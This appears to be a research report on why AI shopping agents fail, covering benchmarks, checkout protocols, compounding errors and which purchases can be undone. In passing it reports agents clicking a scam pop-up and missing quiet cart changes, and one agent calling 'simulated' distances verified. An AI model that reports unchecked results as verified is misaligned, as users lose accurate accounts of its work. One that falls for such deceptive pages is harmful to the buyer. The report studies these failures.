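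| Version of the site | What is different | Checkpoints passed, average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noisy code | Text in fragments, hidden decoy elements | 50% |
| Messy layout | Elements moved, rotated or resized | 46% |
| Failing actions | Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click, with a notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page explains this | 31% |
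| Double click, no notice | The same, without the explanation | 26% |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint on every version. They needed seven steps on the clean sites, while the models averaged between 49 and 80. When actions failed, the students needed about ten.

The biggest drop came when a single click only selected a button and activating it took a double click. The models mostly failed to work this out, and an explicit notice helped surprisingly little. Few shops require double clicks, so the results for failing actions and pop-ups are a better guide to shopping. The drop in those cases was around ten percentage points. Even without disruptions, the models failed nearly half the checkpoints. Newer models would presumably do better in every condition.

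Sites also go down or load only partly. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulated these failures by putting a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy could replace a page with an error message or delay the scripts that make its buttons work. The paper added these faults to three existing benchmarks and tested agents running on GPT-4o.

Network errors reduced the success rate from 12.4% to 3.7% on WebArena, from 17.0% to 4.5% on REAL, which uses copies of popular sites, and from 42% to 2% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites. Server errors reduced it less, to 5.3%, 7.1% and 30%. On WebArena, the agent often gave up, and the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to about three. When Kara and colleagues told the agents to refresh the page, as a person would have, success under network errors rose to 41% on WebVoyager, an almost complete recovery,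 but only to 7.1% on WebArena, and it didn't improve on REAL.

GPT-4o is now a very old model, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current agents. Following the advice to refresh is harmless on a page of search results, but if the page fails just after the agent presses "Place order", the agent has to find out whether the order went through before refreshing.

Kara and colleagues also showed the agents a pop-up offering free bitcoin, and GPT-4o clicked "Accept" in 109 of 112 tasks. The agent that Yang, Cheng and Xie tested a year later fell for WebDecept's ordinary pop-ups in only 2 of 45 runs. The two tests aren't equivalent, but such crude tricks are probably much less of a problem than they were. Quietly changing the cart, however, still worked most of the time.

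### Is the web page the problem?

The shop's database stores the kettle, the plan, the address and the total as separate, labelled entries. The website turns them into a layout for people, and the agent has to recover the entries from that layout. On this view, agents struggle because the interface wasn't meant for them, and the remedy is a better interface.

There is good evidence that a site's interface affects how well agents complete tasks. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of a shop with the same products, prices and stock. The second version also provided product data in a structured format, labelled its buttons and fields more explicitly, and marked how current its information was. Three models each attempted five tasks ten times on each version. They fully succeeded in 49.3% of runs on the first version and 89.3%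 on the second, where they also needed about 30% fewer steps.

The improved shop mostly helped the models read product information. Full success rose from 23% to 100% on extracting product details and from 17% to 93% on comparing products. It rose only from 60% to 77% on the task with several constraints, a difference that could be chance. The remaining errors were mostly wrong choices of product, overlooked constraints and wrong conclusions. The gap between the shops was much smaller when partly correct answers counted, with the models scoring 78% in the ordinary shop and 91% in the improved one. All three models were well behind the best models of 2026, which may benefit less from the extra labels.

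Jiang and colleagues would go further and replace clicks with typed actions, which are functions with named inputs, structured results and documented behaviour. To add the kettle to the cart, an agent would call a function with the product, variant and quantity. The page's defaults of 1.0 litre and two kettles would no longer matter, because the agent would have to state both values. The function could check conditions before and after it runs, for example that the cart has gained exactly one item. Where a site has no suitable API, a developer could write a script that does the clicking and maintain it for everyone.

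In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a user wants seven kinds of furniture with the best possible ratings for at most $1,000 in total. An agent that clicked through the shop picked items one by one until the money ran out, leaving some categories empty. An agent with typed actions collected the prices and ratings, then wrote a short program to compare every combination. Jiang and colleagues report that their prototype completed every one of more than 100 complex tasks, but they compare it with a clicking agent on only two, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

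A single function that handled a whole purchase would be convenient, but it would remove the chance to compare sellers or delivery options along the way.

### Checkout protocols

Shops and AI companies have started to build something similar for buying. Three standards matter most here:

- The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, lets an agent create, update and complete a checkout by exchanging structured messages with the shop, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*.
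- The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched in January 2026 with Shopify and several large retailers, covers everything from product search to tracking the order, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, describes.
- Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds cryptographically signed records, which it calls mandates, of what the buyer authorized and what the shop offered.

Under UCP, the agent starts a checkout session by listing the items it wants. The shop replies with the items, the costs, any messages and a status. For the kettle, the reply would list one item at 4900 cents, delivery at 600, tax at 440 and a total of 5940, with the status "ready_for_complete". If the address were missing, the status would be "incomplete", and the reply would include a message explaining what the shop still needed.

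This addresses many of the problems in the table at the start of the section. The session starts from the agent's own list, so it shouldn't include last week's phone cable. A protection plan would appear as a line with a price. The session expires after six hours unless the shop sets a different time. UCP's *Checkout Capability* forbids an agent's software from completing a purchase on its own if the listed costs don't add up to the total. A repeated request needn't create a second order if it includes an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize the request.

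The protocols can't check whether the order is the one the user wanted. UCP has a standard error for an address the shop can't deliver to, but the user's home is a valid address and a one-litre kettle is a valid item, even if the user wanted a different one. The agent still has to turn the request into the right entries and compare the shop's reply with what the user asked for. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) note in *Get In, Decide, Prove* that AP2's signatures are strong evidence of what the two sides signed, but don't show that the signed cart matched the user's request.

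UCP also makes a new mistake possible because each update replaces the whole session. An agent that changes the address and leaves out another detail could lose that detail.

Web pages also remain part of buying through UCP. Unless the AP2 extension is in use, the agent must hand over to an ordinary checkout screen, where the user reviews and places the order. The shop can also send the buyer to its own site for anything the protocol doesn't handle, such as choosing a delivery slot or approving an order over $500. Handa (2026), presenting UCP at an event of the web standards body W3C, acknowledged that checkout, delivery and loyalty schemes differ between businesses and that one protocol can't force them all into one workflow.

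### How many shops use them

By May 2026, a scan of more than three million websites had found just 26 that had publicly adopted UCP, PPC Land reported. On 17 June, Shopify switched the protocol on by default for all its stores. Shopify's catalogue covers billions of products from millions of merchants, according to its *Agentic commerce for every developer* (2026), so this made UCP available at a very large number of shops.

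UCP adoption is harder to see outside Shopify. In August, the web-analysis company Lumar checked 12 sites and found four working UCP profiles, all on Shopify stores. Target, Walmart, Wayfair and Etsy had none, according to Lumar's *UCP profile*, although they had helped to develop the protocol. The sample is tiny, and a shop without a public profile may still use UCP. Rijo reports that Target and Walmart have let people buy through Google's Gemini since January.

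American merchants can use Google's UCP checkout options only after Google selects them, and merchants in Canada and Australia have to wait until 2027 for the settings page, according to *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, October 2026).

ACP started earlier, in September 2025, when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. According to Fudge's *Shopify Spring '26 Edition*, OpenAI pulled back from that feature in March 2026 and sent buyers to the shops' own checkouts again. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November as another attempt to let people pay through ChatGPT.

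Shopify is also making its ordinary checkout pages easier for agents to use. PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reports that Shopify announced on 28 September that browser agents could now check out on the websites of all its eligible merchants. Shopify, which has done the most to spread UCP, therefore still expects agents to keep using web pages.

Many other sites block agents or don't give them enough information. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two automated visitors that openly identified themselves to 555 merchants' sites, and neither could read the home page at 105 of them. In a related check of 330 online shops, the visitors could work out the full cost of a purchase, including tax and delivery, from the published pages of only 18. They found enough evidence for an overall ranking at just 115.

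## How one wrong step leads to others

The kettle errand takes twenty steps, and mistakes in most of them can end up in the order. In the simplest model, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, so it gets n steps right with probability p^n. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step completes 36% of twenty-step errands without a mistake. At 98% per step the figure is 67%, and at 99% it is 82%.

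This treats every mistake as final, which is too harsh. An agent that misspells "kettle" in the search box can type it again. Suppose the agent errs at a fraction e of its steps, then catches and repairs a fraction c of its errors. The errors that survive occur at the rate e(1 − c), so the agent finishes with none of them with probability (1 − e(1 − c))^n. For twenty steps:

| Right at each step | No errors repaired | 30% repaired | 50% repaired | 90% repaired |
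|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 49% | 60% | 90% |
| 98% | 67% | 75% | 82% | 96% |
| 99% | 82% | 87% | 90% | 98% |

An agent benefits as much from repairing half of its errors as from making half as many. An agent that errs at one step in twenty but repairs 90% of its errors does better than one that errs at one step in a hundred and repairs none.

Counting all twenty steps also overstates the risk, because some mistakes, such as scrolling too far at step 3, don't affect the order. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct order is 67% if all twenty steps must be right, but 85% if only the eight entries that matter when the agent places the order must be right.

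*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps H that an agent can complete with an overall success rate s as H = ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its success rate per step. At 99% per step, the agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent go ten times as far. A 50% chance of success is too low for purchases. To get 99 out of 100 twenty-step errands right without repairing mistakes, the agent can make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

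### When multiplication isn't enough

In an early test on simulated web pages, agents did much worse than the formula predicts. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 tasks that each join two to eight small exercises agents could already do, such as ticking boxes, entering a password and closing a dialog window. Agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 succeeded at 94.0% of the single exercises but only 24.9% of the combinations. Multiplying a 94% success rate across eight exercises gives 61%, so multiplication alone doesn't explain the drop.

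One likely reason is that these agents relied on worked examples and prompts written for the single exercises. The success rate of smaller models that the researchers had trained on the exercises fell less, from 85.4% to 54.8%, which is within the range expected from multiplying the success rates on single exercises. All of these models are now long outdated, and CompWoB is useful mainly as a warning that agents that do well on single exercises may still fail when the exercises are combined.

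Newer models showed a similar pattern in Wang, Bai and colleagues' *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). Their benchmark, HORIZON, joins subtasks into longer and longer tasks on the web, in an operating system, in databases and in a robot simulator. As subtasks were added, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held up or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. On the web, the drop came after very few subtasks.

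HORIZON measures a task's length by the fewest useful actions needed to complete it, so clicking the same dead button 50 times doesn't make a task longer. By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. In one failed shopping run, the agent set the filter to new products only, browsed for a long time, and then put a "Renewed" item in the cart. The agent had applied the user's requirement once and then stopped taking it into account, even though the requirement was still in the text the model received at every step.

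### Errors that come in clusters

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in a purchase they are not. An early choice can change what the agent finds later, so choosing the wrong seller at step 7 changes the delivery options at step 16. One mistaken belief can also affect several steps. An agent that wrongly thinks the shop has filled in the office address will skip steps 14 and 15, and it may still believe this when it reads the order summary.

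The agent's record of its earlier steps also links them to later ones, because the model reads it before choosing what to do next. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in that record cause new ones. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

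Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately, regardless of the total before it. These scores declined too, so the models were getting worse at the task even though it never got harder.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories so that either every earlier answer was correct or a chosen share were wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less affected.

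Models that reason at length before answering, often called thinking models, largely escaped the effect. They could also do many more additions in a single turn, with GPT-5 managing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Buying the kettle takes far fewer steps, and today's models are stronger, so it seems unlikely that a leading agent in late 2026 gets worse at shopping merely because it can see an old typing mistake. A false belief about the order is still a problem, because an agent that reasons carefully from it will click the wrong button.

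### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do after their first mistake on realistic tasks. The researchers collected 2,518 trajectories in programming, science and what they call computer use, and turned some of them into a benchmark named TRAVERSE. The 1,851 computer-use trajectories come from TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a text terminal rather than use a browser.

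Two people looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. They counted a step as a mistake if the agent's decision changed something, was avoidable given what the agent had seen so far, and led away from any route to a solution.

| Runs | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step | Task solved despite a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0% | 40.4% | 72% |
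| Computer use (terminal) | 5.3% | 58.1% | 19% |

Across all three fields, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake.

At a given average error rate, an agent whose mistakes cluster completes more errands without any mistake than it would if its mistakes were scattered at random, but it makes more mistakes in the rest. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, the computer-use rates would imply that 11% of all steps are wrong in the long run and that streaks of wrong steps last 2.4 steps on average. Errors scattered at random at that rate would leave only 9% of twenty-step runs free of mistakes. With clustering, 34% would be free of them (0.947 to the twentieth power), because the errors are concentrated in the other runs.

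Errors causing further errors probably don't explain all of the jump from 5.3% to 58.1%. The figures combine strong and weak models, and easy and hard tasks. A weak model attempting a hard task may get most steps wrong for separate reasons, so its errors occur together without causing one another. The word-and-number experiment avoids this problem because it kept the model and task the same and changed only the history. But the task was artificial, and thinking models mostly did well on it.

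Rahman and colleagues found some more direct evidence of cascades by having a language model read each run and judge whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Bad commands and pointless repetition were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from earlier ones. New mistakes were more often false beliefs or faulty assumptions. In about 43% of failed runs, though, the annotators could find no single mistake that decided the outcome, and problems built up gradually.

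### Noticing and repairing

With 98% accuracy per step, the formula gives 89% of twenty-step errands right if the agent repairs 72% of its errors, but only 72% if it repairs 19%. This comparison is rough because Rahman and colleagues measured these recovery rates per run, and the formula needs them per error.

They attribute the difference to feedback. Programmers write tests, so when an agent breaks something, it can see a test fail. The programming agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved most of the tasks. The terminal agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but had less information about how to fix it.

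A shop's website alerts an agent to some mistakes but not others. If the agent leaves out the postcode, the form names the missing field, which is about as useful as a failing test. If it selects the one-litre kettle by mistake, no warning appears, because the shop sells one-litre kettles. The site only flags orders that it can't process, and nearly all of the eight entries in the kettle order could be wrong without triggering a warning.

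Rahman and colleagues found that, without an error message, agents caught their own mistakes in only about one run in seven. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own. Similarly, a shopping agent might put the wrong kettle in the cart and then press "Place order" correctly.

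### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded where the error entered, how it spread and whether anything along the way contradicted it.

Errors usually began early in a run. In the larger of the two collections, which had 88 of the runs, they typically began 18% of the way through. Most started as a wrong decision or a "fact" that the agent had made up.

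In 72% of the failed runs, the agents received evidence that contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, assigned to check an answer about nearby gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way. Restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, they would have resumed the same bad plan.

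These results make agents look worse than they are, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes any run in which an agent used the evidence and went on to succeed. It can't show how often agents recover, which TRAVERSE is meant to measure. A language model, Claude, also did all the annotation, and no people have checked a sample of it. The annotation has some outside support, since in 59% of the 88 runs Claude's starting point was within one step of the one that human annotators had earlier called decisive.

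Most of the tasks were question answering, and most of the rest were programming. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents did not act on any system they shared with anyone else. Cascades are therefore not limited to purchases. An agent looking up a kettle's price can form a false belief at the second step and defend it to the end, just as an agent buying one can. But the agent making a purchase also uses that belief to fill in the cart, the address and the delivery option, and those entries stay even if it changes its mind.

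Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run from a different collection in which one wrong step led to others. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the company chat, then sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and nobody changed the account name back.

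### The wrong size, from search to doorstep

Suppose the agent correctly selects the 1.7-litre kettle at step 5. When it opens the list of sellers at step 6, the page reloads and switches back to the 1.0-litre version. The agent has already noted "1.7 litres selected" and doesn't check again.

| Step | What the page shows | How the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Choose the seller | The shop's price is $39, down from $49 | A discount |
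| 9. Add to cart | "Added to cart" | The right kettle is in the cart |
| 11. Open the cart | One kettle, 1.0 L, and a phone cable | The cable has to go |
| 16. Choose delivery | Free delivery is due on Thursday | No need to pay $6 for express |
| 18. Read the summary | One kettle, 1.0 L, to the office, total $42.12 | Well under $60 and in time |
| 20. Read the confirmation | An order number | Done |

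The agent makes one mistake, and nearly every step after it is reasonable. It chooses free delivery because the smaller kettle is in a nearby warehouse. The price check gives it more confidence in the wrong order, since a smaller kettle costs less. The page shows the right information at steps 7, 11 and 18, but each time the agent is checking something else.

If the agent noticed the wrong size at step 18, it would still have to go back, remove the small kettle, add the large one and return to checkout. If it forgot to remove the small one, it would have two kettles. If it remembered but kept free delivery, the summary would show one 1.7-litre kettle for the office at $52.92, but the kettle would arrive next Monday because the nearby warehouse has only the small size. The first mistake led the agent to choose free delivery, which suited only the small kettle. To repair the order, the agent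 has to revisit every decision it based on the wrong size.

The mistake is also easier to fix if the agent catches it early. At step 7, the agent could have checked the selected size and corrected it with one click. By step 18, correcting it takes half a dozen clicks, any of which can go wrong, and after step 19 it requires a return through the shop.

### Agents manage much longer tasks than this

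The best objection to all this arithmetic is that agents now finish work far longer than twenty steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced the measure, fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ((log h − log t) · β)

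Here t is the time people need for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t = h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and the best public models reached up to 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in those estimates could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

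These results are hard to explain if agents never repair their errors. Work that would take a programmer 27 hours requires many steps, and an agent that completes it can't be getting every one right, so it must be finding and fixing its mistakes. In the formula, this means c has become large, at least in software.

It is less clear whether c is as large in a shop. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as "self-contained and well-specified", and they are mostly software tasks, where an agent can run its program to see whether it works. Models are still weaker when a task calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Buying a kettle takes much less judgment than designing an evaluation,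 but in both cases the agent can't run a test to find out whether it has the right answer.

The other difficulty is that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to high success rates. People typically needed about four and a half minutes for a ClawBench task, and we can infer little from an agent's 27-hour horizon about how often it should fail at a task that short.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This makes the 50% horizon a half-life, and the 80% horizon about a third as long. On this model, an agent with a 27-hour half-life would fail about one in 500 tasks that take a human four and a half minutes.

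In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate is highest at the beginning of a task and falls from there. With the rate of decline that Hamilton found for most models, the same agent would fail at about one short task in 50. So the two analyses give failure rates that differ tenfold for a task the length of a purchase, even when the agent's headline figure is the same. Ord also compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and found that their estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of 20.

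Both calculations apply curves for software tasks to a very different kind of work, so neither is a forecast for shopping. But they show that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can still get a noticeable share of short errands wrong.

### Does an agent get worse as it goes along?

Hamilton's result seems to contradict the idea that one error makes others more likely. If that were true, an agent's failure rate should rise during a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves are not enough to tell whether this happens, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curves.

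For example, suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing each minute on half of its tasks, the easy ones, and a constant 10% chance on the other half, the hard ones. At the start, its average failure rate is 5.5% a minute. After 30 minutes it has failed nearly all of the hard tasks, so most of the remaining tasks are easy and the average rate has fallen to about 1.5% a minute, even though the agent didn't get better during any task.

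Repeating the same tasks helps to separate these explanations. In the example, the agent completes 39% of the 30-minute tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would succeed twice in a row on 15% of them (0.39 squared). Because half are easy, it does so on 27%. The more consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task, the more its results reflect differences between tasks rather than a failure rate that falls as each task goes on.

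Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. For five leading models in the older set, the results suggested that the rate rises at least part of the time. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. One would expect a rising rate if errors compound, but also if a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao points out that METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

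### Getting it right every time

An agent can attempt a look-up several times and needs to succeed only once, but an agent that buys things every week has to succeed each time. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. Tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, popularized the measure. If an agent got 85% of its orders right and its failures were independent, it would get four orders in a row right 52% of the time, and eight in a row 27% of the time.

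Actual agents are more consistent than that. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were either all successes or all failures. Independence would have produced about 60%. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if four runs all have to succeed. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is only four or five months of progress.

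Agents are less erratic than they were, so the demand for consistency is now a weaker reply to the optimists. But the success rate is still only 50%, and a user who wants 99 good orders out of 100 can't tell from this whether an agent will deliver them.

Another way to make agents more reliable is to have a second model check their work, but leading models are poor at finding exactly where a long run goes wrong. The best of six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 32.3% of the computer-use runs and in an even smaller share of the programming runs. Scout, a small model they trained for the purpose, did better. When Scout chose the most promising of several finished attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems.

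Choosing among finished attempts doesn't work well for shopping, because each finished attempt would place an order. Several agents could each fill a cart and stop before ordering, so that Scout could pick the best one, but agents signed in to the same account would be filling the same cart. Checking before each action, as the Veer program does, suits purchases better. Veer should catch the one-litre kettle, because the user explicitly asked for 1.7 litres and the summary includes the size.

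An agent that simply tries again is less likely to succeed. METR's data include sets of runs that all failed, and an agent that overlooks a changed size on a shop's page will probably overlook it again. If the first attempt got as far as clicking "Place order", the second may leave the user with two kettles of the wrong size.

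## Which actions can be undone, and at what cost

A user who receives two one-litre kettles can probably send both back. Returning them takes some effort and perhaps postage, the refund may take a week, and the office will still have no 1.7-litre kettle on Friday.

Strictly speaking, an action is reversible only if a later action can leave everything exactly as it was. Few actions in a shop meet that standard once someone has placed an order. When a perfect reversal isn't possible, it matters how much can be restored, who can restore it, until when, and at what cost.

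### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent's beliefs from changes to the world outside it. The beliefs are everything the agent has read, noted and concluded, and a program can always roll them back by deleting the latest part of the text that the model receives. Some changes to the outside world are permanent.

They then sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

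| Class | Definition | Cost if the action was a mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It leaves the world unchanged | None | Opening the list of sellers |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | The cost of that other action, usually small | Adding the kettle to the cart |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a later action makes the result acceptable | Always more than zero | Ordering a kettle that the shop will take back |
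| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost | The agent can no longer fully do what the user wants | Deleting the only copy of a file |

An action a is reversible if there is an action a⁻¹ for which exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id, meaning that doing a and then a⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing. An action a is idempotent if exec(a) ∘ exec(a) = exec(a), meaning that doing a twice has the same effect as doing it once.

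The second formula is broader than the description in the table. Selecting the office as the delivery address twice has the same effect as selecting it once, but selecting it still changes the order. This matters for purchases because a shop that ignores repeated requests can make "Place order" safe to repeat without making it possible to undo.

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows from the definitions. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but it can't reduce the cost of repairing one it has already made. A site can reduce that cost by offering a way to cancel, and a process can reduce it by leaving irreversible steps until last, as an ordinary checkout does.

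They also tested how well agents repair their work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 planned events, arranged travel or published reports, and the user changed the request after the agent had acted on the old version. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that knew the final request from the start averaged 3.79. Those that undid or compensated for everything and started again averaged 3.17, and those that went back only as far as the first conflicting action averaged 3.07 while discarding far less work. Agents that ignored the change averaged 1.99. Part of the gap between repairing the work and having the right request from the start may come from the model, an old one, being poor at revising its plans.

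WebOperator divides actions into only "safe" and "destructive", which puts the last three classes together. This is cruder, but an agent can apply it on an unfamiliar site, whereas applying the four classes requires knowing the seller's terms. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, every tool was labeled with its class. A web agent mostly clicks buttons, which don't have class labels, and a click can belong to any of the four classes.

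Zhai and colleagues also propose measuring how forgiving a task is by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. This measure is not very informative for purchases. In the kettle errand, 19 of the 20 steps would count as idempotent or reversible, but most of the cost of a mistake comes from the remaining step.

### Seven cases

Terms vary from seller to seller, so this table describes common arrangements.

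| Action | What can be restored | By whom | Until when | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to a cart | The cart | The agent | The order | A click or two |
| Holding a seat | The seat goes back on sale | The agent, or the site when the hold expires | Usually a matter of minutes | None for the user, but another buyer may have given up |
| Starting a free trial | Future payments stop, but the user may not get a second trial | The user or the agent | The end of the trial | None if cancelled in time, otherwise at least one payment |
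| Ordering a returnable kettle | Most or all of the price | The shop | Dispatch for a cancellation, often a few weeks for a return | Effort, a wait and perhaps postage |
| Ordering fresh food | The price, if the shop hasn't packed the order | The shop | A cut-off shortly before delivery | Usually the full price after the cut-off |
| Buying a non-refundable ticket | Sometimes the taxes or a credit | The seller | Sometimes a short grace period | Most or all of the fare |
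| Sending a message | Nothing once someone has read it, though the sender can follow up with a correction | The sender, if the service allows recall | Often only seconds | Anything from mild embarrassment to a lost job |

The agent can fully reverse only the first of these by itself, and even then it may lose a discount or the last kettle in stock. It needs the seller's cooperation for the kettle, the food and the ticket.

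An action can also move from one class to another over time. If the shop allows free cancellation until it dispatches the kettle, the order is almost reversible for the first few hours, compensable for as long as the shop accepts returns, and irreversible after that. An agent that notices the wrong size on the confirmation page at step 20 can therefore still cancel the order for free. A user who notices it on opening the box has to return the kettle, and one who waits two months may no longer be able to.

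Whether an action can be undone also depends on what the user needs. Returning the wrong kettle fixes the mistake if the user can wait for another, but a refund the following week doesn't solve the problem if they needed the kettle for a meeting on Friday.

### A refunded charge still happened

Suppose the user has $100 in a bank account and the shop charges them twice for the $59.40 kettle. The second charge takes the balance to −$18.80, and the bank adds a $25 overdraft fee. A few days later, the shop refunds one of the charges. The refund corrects the shop's accounts but doesn't cover the bank's fee, so the user has $15.60 instead of the $40.60 that a single charge would have left.

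The refund compensated for the charge but did not undo it. A benchmark that checked only the shop's final records would find one kettle and one payment, so it would count the errand as a success.

Compensating for an earlier action is another task the agent can get wrong. It may return the kettle the user wanted and keep the wrong one, or ask for a refund and not notice that the shop issued store credit instead.

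### Restoring the agent doesn't restore the shop

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state. If something goes wrong, the program can load an earlier copy and let the agent try again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes several such tools. Some restore files and running programs, and one goes back through the pages a browser has visited, but none can undo changes to a shop's order records.

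A restored agent can therefore pay for something twice, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, explain with a bank transfer:

1. The user asks the agent to send Bob $500.
2. The program saves a checkpoint.
3. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the money.
4. A later step crashes, and the program restores the checkpoint.
5. The agent has no record of the transfer, so it makes up a new reference number and sends the money again.

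The bank checks for duplicates by comparing reference numbers. These two differ, so it accepts both transfers and Bob receives $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of restoring a checkpoint, using a simulated bank and an agent running on Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The experiment doesn't measure how often double payments happen in practice, because the researchers set up the conditions that cause them. They also surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none enforced exactly-once execution, which ensures that a required action is neither skipped nor repeated. Users of one framework had reported repeated charges after retries.

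If the program had created the reference number before saving the checkpoint, the agent could have reused it and the bank would have rejected the second transfer. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, a log of irreversible actions that remains intact when the agent is restored. When a restored agent tries to make a payment, a second model compares it with the log. If only details such as the reference number or the time have changed, the agent gets the old receipt instead of paying again. If the recipient is different, the program blocks the payment until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. The researchers haven't yet built or tested this.

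In an ordinary shop, an agent restored to step 18 after ordering the kettle would probably find the cart empty. That is a clue that the order went through, but an agent that doesn't know why the cart is empty may fill it again.

An agent may also pay twice after a timeout, without any checkpoint, if it assumes that the first attempt failed.

### Pairing each action with a remedy

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A shop can use transactions inside its own database, but an agent booking a flight with one company and a hotel with another can't make the two companies share a transaction.

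The usual substitute is a saga, an idea from 1987 database research, which splits the work into separate steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the agent books the flight and then finds that the hotel is full, the program cancels the flight. With more steps, it would run the compensating actions in reverse order.

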